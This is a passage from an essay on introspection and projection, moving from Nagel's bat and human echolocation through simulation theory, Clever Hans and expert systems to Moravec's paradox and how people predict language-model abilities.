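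This may rescue the traditional idea that people have a special relation to their own experience. Smithies acknowledges that it depends on rejecting reliabilism, the theory that a belief is justified only if it comes from a reliable process. Either way, anyone who asked the newcomer what he felt would still get the wrong answer.

Giustina and Kriegel (2017), in *Fact-Introspection, Thing-Introspection, and Inner Awareness*, offer a related defence. They distinguish being aware of one's hunger from being aware that one is mildly hungry. Schwitzgebel's examples cast doubt only on the second, which can go wrong because it involves classifying the experience. The first may be perfectly secure, but people cannot put it into words without classifying it, so it does little to help them describe their experience or compare it with someone else's.

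### Training people to report better

Around 1900 the psychologist E. B. Titchener argued that ordinary introspection was poor but that training could improve it. The psychologist Russell Hurlburt later developed another way to get better reports, called descriptive experience sampling. People carry a beeper that sounds at random moments during the day, and at each beep they note what they were experiencing just before it. An interviewer then goes through the notes with them, usually within a day, and helps them separate what they actually experienced from what they assume they must have experienced. They repeat this over several days, and the interviews are meant to make them better at noticing and describing their experience.

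The method avoids some of the problems above. People report on a single moment instead of generalising about how they usually feel, and introspecting cannot have changed that moment because it was over before they started. But nobody can check a trained report against the experience either. Agreement among trained people could mean that they have all become more accurate, or that they have all picked up the same expectations from the interviewer. Schwitzgebel and Hurlburt together interviewed someone they call Melanie, who described the kind of broad, clear visual field that Schwitzgebel thinks is an illusion. In 2007 he thought training might prevent most errors, but saw no robust scientific support for this.

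### Nagel's bat

Even someone who could describe human experience perfectly might be unable to conceive of any other kind. The best-known argument for this comes from Nagel (1974), in *What is it like to be a bat?*:

1. A creature is conscious if, and only if, there is something it is like for that creature to be itself.
2. Bats are conscious, and most of them perceive the world mainly by echolocation, listening for the echoes of their own shrieks. No human sense works in a similar way.
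3. To form a conception of what an experience is like, one has to take up the point of view of the creature that has it.
4. People can imagine only what they can build from their own experience, so they can take up a bat's point of view at best roughly and partially.
5. Objective knowledge, such as knowledge of a bat's brain, is knowledge that creatures with quite different points of view could share.
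6. Therefore, objective knowledge of a bat does not give us its point of view.

A person who imagines having webbed arms and hanging upside down in an attic is imagining what it would be like for a human to behave like a bat. Nagel wanted to know what it is like for the bat. He contrasts this with lightning, which a Martian without eyes could understand as well as we do. Scientists understand lightning better by disregarding how it looks to humans, but if they disregarded how things are for the bat, they would lose what they were trying to understand.

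Nagel's conclusion is narrower than many readers suppose. He thinks we can ascribe general kinds of experience to bats, such as pain, fear, hunger and a sense of objects in the space ahead. He also treats the difficulty of understanding other minds as a matter of degree, since a sighted person already finds it hard to conceive of the experience of someone blind and deaf from birth. He suspects that human nature may permanently prevent us from fully understanding bats, but he doesn't conclude that the mind is non-physical. He proposes an "objective phenomenology" that would describe the structure of experiences to creatures that cannot have them, much as one might try to explain vision to a person who has never seen. Nagel later complained that a critic had taken him to mean that we can know nothing of what it is like to be a bat. He said that what researchers had since discovered about bats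 was exactly what he had in mind.

Dennett denies that objective knowledge leaves out anything important. He imagines a game in which one player describes a bat's experience and the other looks for facts that rule the description out. If the first player says that a bat perceives a distant eagle by echolocation, the second can object that echolocation works only over a few metres for bats. If the description instead puts the eagle two metres away, the players need experiments to find out whether a bat could make out its feathers. Dennett would provisionally accept any description that survives these tests, because we accept other people's accounts of their experience in the same way.

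A defender of Nagel can reply that the game shows what information a bat uses, and that much of it may never enter the bat's experience. Dennett thinks this objection assumes that consciousness is an inner light that is either on or off regardless of what the brain is doing. He and Nagel could therefore accept every finding about bats and still disagree about whether the findings left anything out.

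Akins (1993), in *What is it Like to Be Boring and Myopic?*, challenges the second premise. She draws on neuroscience to argue that bats may have no point of view at all, and that objective research therefore brings us closer to the truth about their experience. She describes bats as following fixed behavioural scripts and simple control loops. *Strong Neurophilosophy and the Matter of Bat Consciousness* argues that the experimental evidence shows bats to be more than automatons of this kind. Nagel could have chosen another animal. But if Akins is right even in principle, we can learn a good deal about an animal's point of view by studying it from the outside, because such study can show that the animal has no experience to imagine.

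### Human echolocation

Nagel's second premise also includes the claim that humans have no sense like the bat's. Schwitzgebel and Gordon (2000), in *How Well Do We Know Our Own Conscious Experience?*, argue that this is false, and that people believe it because they don't know their own experience.

*Human Echolocation*, a later version of the paper, describes a 1944 experiment in which Michael Supa and colleagues asked blind people and blindfolded sighted people to walk towards a large board and stop as close as they could without touching it. After about 30 trials, the sighted people did about as well as the blind. The researchers then made it harder to hear, first by having people walk in socks, then by plugging their ears, and finally by playing noise into them. Performance got steadily worse until everyone walked into the board every time. In later experiments, blindfolded people could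 tell a triangle, a square and a circle apart by sound more often than expected by chance. Schwitzgebel tried this and got nine out of ten right. Someone guessing would get a score that good about once in 2,800 attempts.

Readers can get a sense of this by closing their eyes, making a steady hissing noise and moving a hand towards and away from their mouth. Most people can hear roughly where the hand is, although it makes no sound.

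One of Supa's blind participants was sure that he detected obstacles through sensations in his forehead and that sounds only distracted him. He changed his mind after many trials and several collisions. Many blind people once shared his belief, and writers called the ability "facial vision". But people still avoided obstacles with a cloth over their face, as long as their ears were free, and did badly when their ears were blocked.

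These experiments show that people have an ability they don't know about. Schwitzgebel and Gordon also want to show that people are wrong about their experience, which is harder because someone approaching a wall may hear only her own voice change and infer that the wall is there. Similarly, if someone throws a blanket over a speaker and muffles his voice, a listener does not hear the blanket. Schwitzgebel and Gordon reply that there is no sharp line between objects that make a sound and objects that alter it, and that people who try the demonstrations often say they were mistaken about their experience as well as their ability. In the case of facial vision, however, some people go on feeling pressure on their face even when they know they are using sound, so the blind man may have described his sensations correctly and misjudged only where his information came from.

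Schwitzgebel ends by admitting that he is not fully convinced himself. Sitting in his office, he cannot tell whether he really hears the silent wall to his left. If his thesis is right, we should expect him to be unsure.

If Schwitzgebel and Gordon are even partly right, the bat is somewhat less alien than Nagel thought. Nagel says in a note that someone who knew what it was like for a blind person to find objects by tapping a cane might be able to imagine a bat's sonar roughly. He did not realise that sighted readers also had some experience of this kind. A bat's echolocation is still far finer than ours, so the gap remains wide. The example complicates the argument from self-ignorance, in which people who misunderstand themselves project their mistakes onto other minds. In this case, people overlooked part of their own experience, which made another mind seem stranger than it was.

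### Predicting a creature without sharing its experience

Someone who cannot imagine echolocation can still predict much of what a bat will do. For example, if a bat's echolocation works over only a few metres, a bat relying on it in the dark will not start to steer around a silent obstacle 50 metres away. Nagel's argument is compatible with such predictions, because they rest on knowledge of the bat's senses and behaviour, which he agreed we can have. He even doubted that an organism's being conscious implies anything about how it behaves, although he accepted that experiences cause behaviour.

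Having an experience does not guarantee a better prediction. Only Supa's blind participant knew firsthand what approaching the board was like for him. His theory about his forehead implied that he would stop in time even with his ears blocked, but he walked into the board. A researcher who knew only that he relied on sound would have predicted the collision.

Not knowing what a creature experiences becomes a problem when people have no other evidence about the creature and imagine themselves in its place instead. For example, someone who pictures flying through a pitch-dark attic will expect a bat to hit the beams, which it can detect by echolocation.

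## Do people understand others by consulting their own minds?

The argument from self-ignorance assumes that people model other minds on their own. Someone who predicts a bat's flight by imagining themselves in a dark attic does this, but people may not usually predict one another this way. Supporters of simulation theory and theory theory have disagreed about this since the 1980s, and the answer affects how much harm poor self-knowledge can do.

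### Simulation and theory

Suppose Maria wants to predict whether her friend Ben will take a job in another city. According to simulation theory, she imagines being in his position, with his salary, his elderly parents and his dislike of cold weather. She then makes the decision as if it were her own, and attributes the result to Ben instead of acting on it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Folk Psychology as Mental Simulation*, simulators do not need general information about how people's minds work, because they use their own minds to reproduce the process. Robert Gordon and Jane Heal independently proposed versions of this theory in 1986, and Alvin Goldman and others developed it.

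According to theory theory, Maria consults her beliefs instead. She may think that people rarely move away from parents who need care, and that Ben cares more about family than money. She may hold many such beliefs without being able to state them, just as she follows grammar rules she could not write down. The psychologist Alison Gopnik argues that children build such a theory and revise it in response to evidence, much as scientists do.

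*Against simulation* (Saxe, 2005) illustrates the difference with an inner tube that shoots out of a spiral waterslide above a pool. Even someone who knows no physics can predict where the tube will land by sending a miniature tube down a scale model of the slide. Another way is to reason from beliefs about motion, but many people who do this wrongly draw a path to the water that keeps curving with the bend of the slide.

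In *How we know our own minds*, Carruthers (2009) argues that people interpret themselves with the same faculty they use to interpret others. He thinks people can introspect what they perceive and imagine, but not what they believe, want or intend. On his view, a guest who realises that she wants to leave a party has interpreted her own restlessness and a passing image of her bed, so quickly and unconsciously that she seems to have observed the wish directly. He draws on the many experiments in which people confabulate. His view can also explain why the renters whom Morris and colleagues studied described their choices better than paid observers did, since each renter had images and feelings to interpret that no observer could see.

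Some brain evidence fits this account. In *The neurocognitive basis of confabulatory introspection*, Vogel (2024) scanned people while they gave reasons for choices they had not made, and found activity in the network that people use to make sense of others. But people might interpret themselves only when they have no real reason to report, so these scans are weak evidence about where true explanations come from.

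If Carruthers is right, the first premise is backwards, at least for beliefs and desires. It would also be backwards if Nisbett and Wilson were right about how people explain their own behaviour.

### How much do people project?

Whichever theory is right, people often attribute their own knowledge, preferences and feelings to others. In 1990 Elizabeth Newton, a graduate student at Stanford, asked people to tap out the rhythm of a well-known song while someone else tried to name it. According to Temple Law School's *Brain Lessons*, the tappers expected listeners to succeed half the time, but listeners identified only 3 of 120 songs. The tappers could hear the tune in their heads and did not allow for listeners hearing only the taps. The effect is very large, but replications of the study are hard to find.

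Psychologists call this difficulty in setting aside what one knows the curse of knowledge, and they have tested it more thoroughly with a different task. Susan Birch and Paul Bloom told people about Vicki, who leaves her violin in a blue container. While she is out, her sister moves the violin to another container and rearranges them all. Vicki has no way of knowing that the violin is now in the red container. Yet people who had been told it was there rated her as more likely to look in the red container than did people who had been told only that the violin was moved.

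This effect seems real but small. Ryskin and Brown-Schmidt (2014), in *Do Adults Show a Curse of Knowledge in False-Belief Reasoning?*, ran seven larger experiments and estimated the effect at less than half its original size. FORRT's *The Curse of Knowledge in Reasoning About False Beliefs*, an entry in an online record of replications, lists one other attempt, which failed. Other researchers have found the effect again, including Farrar and Ostojić (2018), who tested about 1,300 participants across three experiments in *Does social distance modulate adults' egocentric biases when reasoning about false beliefs?*

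People also overestimate how many others would act as they do. In 1977 Lee Ross and colleagues asked students to walk around campus wearing a large sign that read "REPENT". Those who agreed thought that 60% of students would do the same, while those who refused thought that only 27% would agree. FORRT's *The "false consensus effect"* reports that Many Labs 2, a large collaboration that repeated well-known psychology experiments, replicated this effect in 2018. Projecting in this way is sometimes reasonable. A student who would wear the sign has learned something about one student, and if she knows little about the others, she should somewhat raise her estimate of how many would wear it.

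People's bodily feelings also affect how they think other people feel. *Changing Places* (Van Boven, Loewenstein and colleagues, 2013) describes an experiment in which visitors to a campus gym read about three hikers lost without food or water. Of those about to exercise, 57% thought that thirst would bother the hikers more than hunger, compared with 88% of those who had just exercised. When asked how they would feel if they were lost themselves, 61% of the first group and 92% of the second said thirst would bother them more. Once the researchers took these predictions into account, people's thirst was no longer related to their answers about the hikers. This fits the idea that people imagine their own reaction and then attribute it to someone else, but they may also have given matching answers because the two questions were similar and on the same form.

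*Projection of visceral needs* (Ahn, Oettingen and Gollwitzer, 2017) also found that people projected their thirst onto others, and did so more when the thirst was strong and they had not been able to quench it. In *Polar Opposites* (The Jury Expert, 2012), Ed O'Brien and Phoebe Ellsworth describe testing whether people do this with everyone. They asked students, some at a freezing bus stop and others in a warm library, about a hiker lost in winter who was either a left-wing Democrat or a right-wing Republican. In another experiment, students ate salty snacks with or without water.

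| Share of students who chose the feeling as the hiker's worst | Hiker shares their politics | Hiker opposes their politics |
|---|---|---|
| Cold, according to students outdoors | 94% | 55% |
| Cold, according to students indoors | 57% | 63% |
| Thirst, according to thirsty students | 71% | 37% |
| Thirst, according to students who had water | 20% | 26% |

Students projected strongly onto hikers who shared their politics and hardly at all onto those who didn't. But politics doesn't affect how cold someone gets in the snow, so projecting onto the other hikers would have made just as much sense.

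Farrar and Ostojić found no such limit. In their version of the violin story, the character looking for a hidden ball was a white European like the participants, a West African or a dog. When participants knew where the ball was, their estimate of the chance that the character would look there was 13 percentage points higher for the European, 8 for the West African and 14 for the dog. Participants might have assumed that the dog could smell the ball, so they redesigned the task to prevent this and ran it twice more. Across the three experiments, the bias was about as large for a dog as for someone of the participants' own group.

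The difference may lie in what people were projecting. People find it hard to disregard a fact they know, whoever they are thinking about, but they may treat their own thirst as a clue only when the other person seems to be like them. The two lines of research also differ in other ways. In an earlier experiment by Todd and colleagues, however, German participants showed the curse of knowledge with a German character but not a Turkish one.

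### The argument from error

Projection looks like evidence for simulation, because someone who uses their own mind as a model of another's will tend to leave too much of themselves in it. Saxe accepts that simulation theory can explain the curse of knowledge, but argues that other mistakes show people using a theory. Someone who used a scale model of a slide to predict where a tube would land would sometimes be wrong, but their errors would fall on every side of the right answer, while people with a false theory of motion all miss in the same direction. Many mistakes about minds also lean in one direction.

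Saxe cites an experiment by Ted Ruffman in which a four-year-old and an adult sit in front of a dish of red and green beads and a dish of yellow ones. Someone moves a bead from the mixed dish into a bag, and only the child knows that it is green. When asked what colour the adult thinks it is, most children say red. If they were projecting their own knowledge, they would say green, and if they were simulating the adult's ignorance, they would say that the adult doesn't know. Saxe concludes that they hold a false theory that ignorant people always get things wrong.

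In Stanley Milgram's obedience experiment, one of Saxe's examples from adults, 26 of 40 people obeyed orders to give what they believed were electric shocks, up to the strongest available. Fourteen Yale students who read a full description predicted that at most 3 people in 100 would go that far. Adults can also be too cynical. Justin Kruger and Thomas Gilovich asked married people how often they were responsible for good and bad events in the marriage, and how their spouse would answer. People expected their spouse to take credit for the good events and avoid blame for the bad ones, but husbands and wives claimed about as much responsibility for the bad events as for the good ones. Saxe thinks people overestimate how rational others are in general, and how selfish they are where their culture has taught them to look for selfishness.

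Short and Riggs (2016), in *Defending simulation theory against the argument from error*, reply that people simulate others without reproducing their biases. The Yale students were calm, and nobody in a white coat was giving them orders, so imagining the experiment didn't trigger their own tendency to obey. For the beads, Short and Riggs suggest that the child has to suppress the fact that the bead is green to think like the adult. This also blocks "green" as an answer, which leaves red.

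The best evidence for their reply comes from another experiment, in which Ross and colleagues told participants that they were good or bad at distinguishing real suicide notes from fake ones. The researchers then admitted that they had made up the scores, but the participants went on believing them. Students who only read about this experiment usually failed to predict the result. People who watched it through a one-way mirror, however, also went on believing the scores. Watching the experiment seems to have triggered the bias in their own minds.

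Watching does not always have this effect. Students who secretly observed Milgram's experiment were astonished at how far people went. Short and Riggs rightly say that these observers were under less pressure than the participants, but they could explain almost any wrong prediction by saying that the simulation lacked some bias. To test their idea, researchers would have to say in advance which biases an observer will share.

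The marriage study is harder to reconcile with the view that people understand others by consulting their own minds. Kruger and Gilovich asked students who did not know the couples to make the same predictions and explain them. At least once, 83% of the students explicitly gave a theory about people, saying they would answer in ways that made themselves look good. Short and Riggs point out that a prediction can match a theory without having come from it, and the students may have thought of their explanations afterwards.

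Some supporters of simulation point to mirror neurons, brain cells that respond both when a monkey grasps something and when it sees someone else do so, and suggest that people understand others by mirroring them automatically. *The neural evidence for simulation is weaker than I think you think* (Saxe, 2009) gives the example of a man who finds his gym closed on a Monday and then remembers that it is a national holiday. We easily understand that he had forgotten, although forgetting has no outward sign and does not feel like anything. *Simulation trouble* (Gallagher) objects that mirroring cannot explain how people attribute states they do not share, as when someone frightened by a stranger sees that the stranger is angry. These are good objections to automatic mirroring, but they do not apply to Maria, who deliberately pretends to be in Ben's position.

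Maria probably uses both methods. She needs beliefs about Ben before she can pretend to be him, and she may then use her own mind to work out what would follow. Saxe agrees that a mixture could explain the errors she describes, but notes that it loses the simplicity that made simulation theory attractive. The premise that people use their own minds as models for other minds is therefore partly true.

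### Why similarity matters more than self-knowledge

A simulator can be right about someone else while being wrong about herself. To see why, let *f* stand for the process by which a person turns a situation into a decision:

simulated prediction = *f*<sub>self</sub>(the situation as she imagines it)

actual decision = *f*<sub>other</sub>(the situation as the other person faces it)

Maria's simulated decision will match Ben's actual one if their decision processes work alike and she imagines his situation accurately enough. Her beliefs about how her own process works do not affect the match. She may think that she decides about jobs by comparing salaries when she really decides by how much she would miss her friends. Simulating the decision will still give her the right answer if Ben decides as she really does. If he decides differently, even a perfect understanding of herself will not make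 the simulation correct.

If she uses a theory, her prediction is *T*(the situation as she imagines it), where *T* is what she believes about how people decide. If she arrived at *T* by introspection, her mistake about salaries carries over into her prediction about Ben. But she can correct a theory. After seeing several friends turn down well-paid jobs abroad, she can stop assuming that salary decides the choice, even if she still misunderstands her own motives. Someone who reads about Milgram's results can likewise expect more obedience in future without ever having felt pressure to obey the experimenter.

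Self-ignorance can still harm a simulation by affecting what goes into it. Suppose a shopkeeper does not know that people favour stockings on the right. If she actually chooses a pair from a table, she may well take the one on the right, as her customers will. But if she only imagines choosing, she will probably leave out the stockings' positions, because she doesn't think they matter. On Goldman's version of the theory, a person also has to recognise the state her simulation produces before she attributes it to someone else. A man who mistakes his own anger for tiredness could then attribute tiredness to a colleague who is angry.

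The best evidence for the argument from self-ignorance comes from strong emotion. Van Boven and colleagues asked some people to dance to "Super Freak" in front of an audience for $5, and others in the room only to imagine facing this choice. People who are not facing such a performance themselves overestimate how willing others will be to perform. According to Van Boven and colleagues, this happens because people underestimate how much embarrassment would affect them and then assume the same of others.

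But the false belief about oneself may not be causing the false belief about others. A calm person who imagines being on stage runs her decision process in a calm state, so she mispredicts both her future self and the stranger. Better self-knowledge would still help, because someone who had learned that she loses her nerve in front of an audience could allow for this in both predictions, using a theory to correct her simulation.

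### A friend, a foreigner and a system without human motives

Ben is a good subject for simulation because his mind works much like Maria's, she knows a lot about his circumstances, and she has years of his behaviour to check her beliefs against. But closeness can make people feel they understand more than they do. Van Boven and colleagues cite a study in which women who had just given birth felt they understood other new mothers better than women pregnant with their first child did, but were no better at identifying what those mothers were thinking.

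Trying harder to imagine someone's point of view doesn't seem to help either. *Perspective Mistaking*, by Eyal, Steffel and Epley, reports 25 experiments on whether telling people to adopt another person's perspective makes them more accurate, and finds no such benefit. Epley told the University of Chicago Magazine that the way to get someone's perspective is to ask for it. The experiments suggest that Maria would learn more by phoning Ben than by thinking about him for another hour. They do not show that simulation is useless, since people may already be simulating before anyone tells them to.

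Simulation should still work for thirst, pain and fear of falling in someone from a distant culture, because the processes behind these are much the same in everyone. It is less reliable for anything that depends on what people have learned to value or expect. For example, a guest who would not mind a visitor refusing a second helping at his own table may predict that his host won't mind either. If the host regards a refusal as an insult, the guest will be wrong, even though both of them feel insults in the same way. He cannot learn this by looking inward, but he can ask or watch other guests. The students who stopped projecting cold and thirst onto their political opponents made the opposite mistake, ignoring their own experience when it would have been a fair guide.

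Simulation loses its justification when the other system has no human motives. A person can still ask what they would do in its place, but the answer describes what a human would do there. In 2008 Yudkowsky warned against using human empathy to predict non-human optimisers, meaning processes that search for ways to achieve some result. His example was natural selection. Some biologists had expected selection between groups to make animals breed less, so that there would be enough food for all. In the 1970s Michael Wade tested this by repeatedly selecting flour beetles from the smallest populations. The adults evolved to eat eggs and larvae rather than to breed less.

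Yudkowsky's explanation is that people looking for a way to keep a population small think of the solutions that a human would find acceptable. Natural selection does not filter solutions this way. The biologists may also have erred for other reasons, such as overestimating how strongly selection acts on groups. But the example shows that someone can know an optimiser's target and still predict the wrong means of reaching it. Even if the biologists had understood human motives perfectly, they could not have predicted from this what the beetles would do, although they might have noticed that they were overlooking options.

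People can still predict such systems from theory and observation. A biologist who has seen Wade's results can expect cannibalism next time without feeling sympathy for the beetles. A language model is a harder case because it learns from human writing and often answers as a person would. Someone who imagines how they would reply to an insult may correctly predict the model's reply. But similar answers do not show that similar processes produced them, and a person who relies on simulation will get no warning when the model stops behaving like a human.

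## What happens when people expect animals and machines to think like humans?

The biologists who expected natural selection to keep animal populations small by gentle means were treating selection as if it shared human preferences. This is an example of anthropomorphism, which means attributing human mental traits to something without adequate evidence that it has them. People also do this with animals and computers. In the 1960s, users of ELIZA, a chatbot that mostly turned their own statements back into questions, credited it with understanding. In *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models*, Freire, Nahon and colleagues (2026) suggest that people interpret other things through their own mental life because it comes to mind so easily, and that they may do so even when they know they are talking to a computer. They also describe a theory that evolution made people too ready to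 detect minds, since mistaking a bush for a predator is less dangerous than failing to recognize a real one.

Someone who misjudges an animal or a machine may misunderstand the human mind they are using as a model, or may know too little about the other mind. To tell which, we can ask whether they would still make the mistake if they knew their own mind perfectly but had learned nothing else.

### Clever Hans

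In the early 1900s Wilhelm von Osten, a retired Berlin schoolteacher, showed crowds a horse named Hans that seemed to do arithmetic. When someone asked Hans to add two numbers, he tapped out the answer with his hoof. In 1904 a commission that included a zoo director and a circus manager found no trickery. Hans was often right even when von Osten was away and a stranger asked the question, which seemed to rule out a secret code.

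The psychologist Oskar Pfungst then tried questions that the questioner could not answer. For example, someone would hold up a numbered card without looking at it. Hans was nearly always right when the questioner knew the number and nearly always wrong otherwise. He also failed when he couldn't see the questioner.

Pfungst eventually found that Hans was responding to people's movements. After asking a question, people leaned forward very slightly to watch the hoof, and Hans began to tap. When Hans reached the right number, they relaxed and their heads rose a little, and he stopped. Pfungst later took the horse's place in his laboratory. People thought of a number, and he tapped until he saw their heads move. He usually got it right. Even after Pfungst knew about the movements, he kept making them when he questioned Hans.

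Writers usually tell the story of Clever Hans as a warning against overrating animals, but it also involves the questioners' ignorance of themselves. They thought they were only watching, and this mistake led them to credit Hans with their own arithmetic. Better introspection might not have helped, because they did not know what their bodies were doing, and Pfungst found out by watching them. They also underrated Hans's ability to read human posture, which was finer than the commission's.

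AI researchers now say a system shows a "Clever Hans" effect when it gets the right answers from an irrelevant cue. In 2019 Sebastian Lapuschkin and colleagues reported that an image classifier recognised horses partly by a source tag that appeared on many horse pictures in its training data.

### Morgan's canon and the opposite error

The British psychologist Conwy Lloyd Morgan had proposed a rule against such mistakes in 1894. The rule, known as Morgan's canon, is that we should not explain an animal's action by a higher mental faculty if a lower one can explain it. His fox terrier, Tony, could open the garden gate by putting his head under the latch and lifting it. Morgan had seen Tony discover this by accident as the dog looked out through the railings, and then take weeks to do it reliably. A visitor who hadn't seen this might have concluded that Tony understood latches.

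Morgan thought researchers could interpret an animal's behaviour only after studying their own mental processes by introspection, so he accepted the first premise of the argument from self-ignorance, at least for psychologists. He also accepted explanations that appealed to a higher faculty if the animal had shown that faculty in other ways. Critics have since asked what makes one faculty "lower" than another, and why the lower one should be the more likely explanation.

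The primatologist Frans de Waal thought that this kind of caution had also produced errors. In 1997 he introduced the word "anthropodenial" for a refusal to see traits that humans and other animals share. Chimpanzees often kiss after a fight, and de Waal objected to colleagues who would call this only "mouth-to-mouth contact". He argued that when closely related species act alike in similar circumstances, the simplest assumption is that their mental processes are similar, since otherwise evolution would have had to produce the same behaviour twice by different means.

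People can also miss a real similarity by running the wrong experiment. Early tests suggested that elephants do not recognise themselves in mirrors, but the mirrors were much smaller than an elephant. In 2006 Joshua Plotnik, de Waal and Diana Reiss gave three elephants at the Bronx Zoo a mirror big enough to show the whole animal. One repeatedly touched a mark on her head that she could see only in the mirror. Even perfect self-knowledge might not have led the earlier researchers to use a larger mirror.

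De Waal's argument from evolution is strong for chimpanzees but weaker for octopuses, whose last common ancestor with us lived more than 500 million years ago. It does not apply to machines, which share no ancestors with us.

### Comparing machines with an idealised human

People who compare animals or machines with humans may be wrong about the humans. In 2013 the philosopher Cameron Buckner introduced the term "anthropofabulation" for this mistake, combining "anthropocentrism" with "confabulation". Researchers who make it use human performance as the standard for real intelligence, and they overestimate that performance. For example, they might deny that chimpanzees understand what others can see, because the chimpanzees may only be responding to cues such as the direction of a face, but not ask how much people rely on the same cues.

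Buckner has since applied this point to AI. In Nisbett and Wilson's experiment, shoppers favoured the stockings on the right and gave other reasons for their choice. If a language model can't really reason because irrelevant details change its answers and it then invents explanations for them, those shoppers couldn't reason either.

An unfair test can have the same effect as an inflated standard. In 2021 Yair Lakretz and colleagues reported that language models did worse than chance, and people better, on some sentences with one clause nested inside another. But the people had practised first, while the models had seen no examples of the task. When Andrew Lampinen put a few examples before the test sentences, the largest models did better than the people had.

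Buckner's point defeats a bad argument against language models, but it doesn't show that they think as we do, since two systems can make the same mistake for different reasons. It also shows a second way that ignorance about ourselves can distort our view of other minds. In the argument at the start, people wrongly believe they have certain traits and assume that another mind shares them. Here they notice that the other mind lacks those traits and conclude that it is inferior. Better self-knowledge would correct this mistake even if they learned nothing new about the machine.

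### Experts who could not state their rules

In 1966 Michael Polanyi, a chemist turned philosopher, wrote that "we can know more than we can tell". People can pick out a friend's face in a crowd without being able to say how. Cyclists who start to fall to the right turn the handlebars to the right, which brings the bicycle back under them, but few could tell a learner to do this.

This became an engineering problem in the 1970s and 1980s, when companies and universities built expert systems, programs that stored a specialist's knowledge as if–then rules. A medical program might contain a rule that if a bacterium has a certain shape and reacts to a certain stain, it probably belongs to a certain family. An engineer got the rules by interviewing the specialist, trying the program on real cases and asking the specialist about its mistakes. This often took months. Edward Feigenbaum, who led much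 of this work at Stanford, called the process the field's bottleneck.

Some specialists explained their methods at length, but their explanations were wrong. In 1983 Paul Johnson described a professor of medicine whose lectures on diagnosis did not match what he did with patients. When Johnson pointed this out, the professor said he didn't know how he made a diagnosis. He needed something to teach, so he made up plausible-sounding methods and hoped his students could make them work.

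In 1980 Ryszard Michalski and Richard Chilausky compared two sets of rules for diagnosing soybean diseases. One came from interviewing a plant pathologist, and a program inferred the other from several hundred diagnosed plants. The program's rules did better on new plants. This showed that engineers could get a working system without asking anyone to explain their thinking. It did not show that the program had discovered how the pathologist thought, because a rule can give the right diagnosis without being the one an expert follows.

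The renters Morris and colleagues studied did much better at describing their choices, but they had a table listing every attribute. Much of an expert's skill is noticing which attributes to consider, and people seem to be worse at reporting that.

This failure fits the argument from self-ignorance better than any other in this history. The engineers tried to build a mind from human descriptions of human thinking, and those descriptions left out most of what mattered. Most current AI systems learn from examples instead, so their builders no longer depend on such descriptions.

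### Moravec's paradox

People can't explain some of the skills they find very easy to use. In 1988 the roboticist Hans Moravec wrote that it was comparatively easy to make computers perform like adults on intelligence tests or at draughts, but difficult or impossible to give them a one-year-old's skills of perception and movement. *On logic and generative AI* (2024) quotes his remark that "we are all prodigious olympians in perceptual and motor areas", so good that we make difficult things look easy. According to You On AI's *Moravec's Paradox*, he also described this kind of knowledge as usually unconscious. If he was right, people expected robots to master walking and seeing quickly because they didn't know how much work their own brains did to perform these tasks.

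*Moravec's paradox and its implications* (Erdil, 2024) compares multiplying ten-digit numbers with outlining each cat in a photograph. Most people find the multiplication very hard to do in their heads and the outlining easy. Computers could do the multiplication in the 1950s but did not match people at outlining objects until the 2010s.

In AI as Normal Technology's *Fact checking Moravec's paradox*, the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan objects that nobody has ever tested the common claim that tasks hard for people are easy for machines, and vice versa. He argues that the claim reflects what AI researchers find worth working on and can't predict which problems AI will solve next. Nobody writes papers about tasks that are easy for both people and machines, such as telling whether a room is dark, and researchers may avoid tasks that look hopeless for both. The tasks that people discuss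 would then be mostly those on which humans and machines differ.

Narayanan's essay is part of a wider case against predictions of imminent superintelligence. The Berkman Klein Center's *Fact checking Moravec's paradox* (2026) quotes him as saying that much of his writing rests on the idea that superhuman AI reasoning is a myth. That idea proved wrong within the year, at least in mathematics. djbinder's *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (2026) describes frontier AI systems as superhuman at solving open problems, and reports that Levent Alpöge proved the Riemann hypothesis in November with Anthropic's Claude models. But Narayanan's objection to the paradox does not depend on this idea.

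*A theory-based AI automation exposure index* (2025) tries to make the paradox measurable by applying it to American jobs. It uses four indirect measures, one of which is how much people differ in their ability to do a task. The reasoning is that evolution has had a long time to perfect skills such as touch and balance, so nearly everyone has them to a similar degree, and these skills should be hard for machines. Narayanan calls the evolutionary explanation highly dubious. This measure could help settle the matter, because researchers could check whether machines take longer to master the tasks on which people differ least.

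In *Human Learning about AI*, Dreyfuss and Raux (2024) gave 414 multiple-choice maths problems to people and to ChatGPT 3.5, and measured each problem's difficulty by the share of people who got it wrong. ChatGPT answered 82% correctly, against 67% for the average person, but it did worse than people on the problems they found easy. Its success on a problem was unrelated to how hard people found it. If the slogan were literally true, ChatGPT should have done best on the problems people found hardest. The result supports Erdil's more modest claim that human difficulty tracks AI difficulty weakly at best, though the study covers only one subject and one model, which is now old.

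Which tasks are easy for AI also depends on the system. Computers have multiplied long numbers since the 1950s, but djbinder recalls that only a few years ago people mocked the leading language models for failing to multiply reliably.

### Expecting abilities to come together

People who can solve hard maths problems can almost always solve easy ones, and people who play chess brilliantly can also hold a conversation. In *Gödel, Escher, Bach* (1979), the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter guessed that chess programs would never beat everyone. He thought a program that good would have general intelligence, and might turn down a game because it was bored with chess and wanted to talk about poetry. In 1997 Deep Blue, which could only play chess, beat the world champion by examining about 200 million positions a second.

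Hofstadter offered this as speculation, and he was right about people. But even if he had known exactly how he chose his own moves, he could not have inferred from that that a fast enough search would let a computer do without human methods. Evidence about chess programs would have helped more, and some already existed. In 1978 the program Chess 4.7 had won a game against an international master.

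*Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI* (2023) found that people expected an AI system's different abilities to be highly correlated, even after seeing evidence to the contrary. Language models that do well on one test do tend to do well on others, but a model that has just solved a hard problem may still fail an easy one.

Dreyfuss and Raux tested whether people expect ChatGPT to struggle with the same maths problems that humans do. They asked 911 people to predict whether ChatGPT would solve particular problems, and 222 people to predict whether a randomly chosen person would. Both groups expected less success on problems that people find harder. The effect was about half as strong for ChatGPT, but accurate predictions would have shown no effect. The researchers then revealed how ChatGPT had done on a different problem. People lost more confidence in it when it had failed an easy problem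 than when it had failed a hard one, and gained more when it had solved a hard problem than when it had solved an easy one. This is a sensible way to judge a student, but it was misleading for ChatGPT.

In another experiment, 117 people repeatedly chose whether a human or an AI should solve a maths problem, and saw whether their choice had succeeded. Humans solved 78% of the easy problems and 23% of the hard ones, while the AI solved 66% of both. The best strategy was therefore to give the easy problems to humans and the hard ones to the AI. After 60 rounds, the participants chose who would solve a final set of ten easy and ten hard problems.

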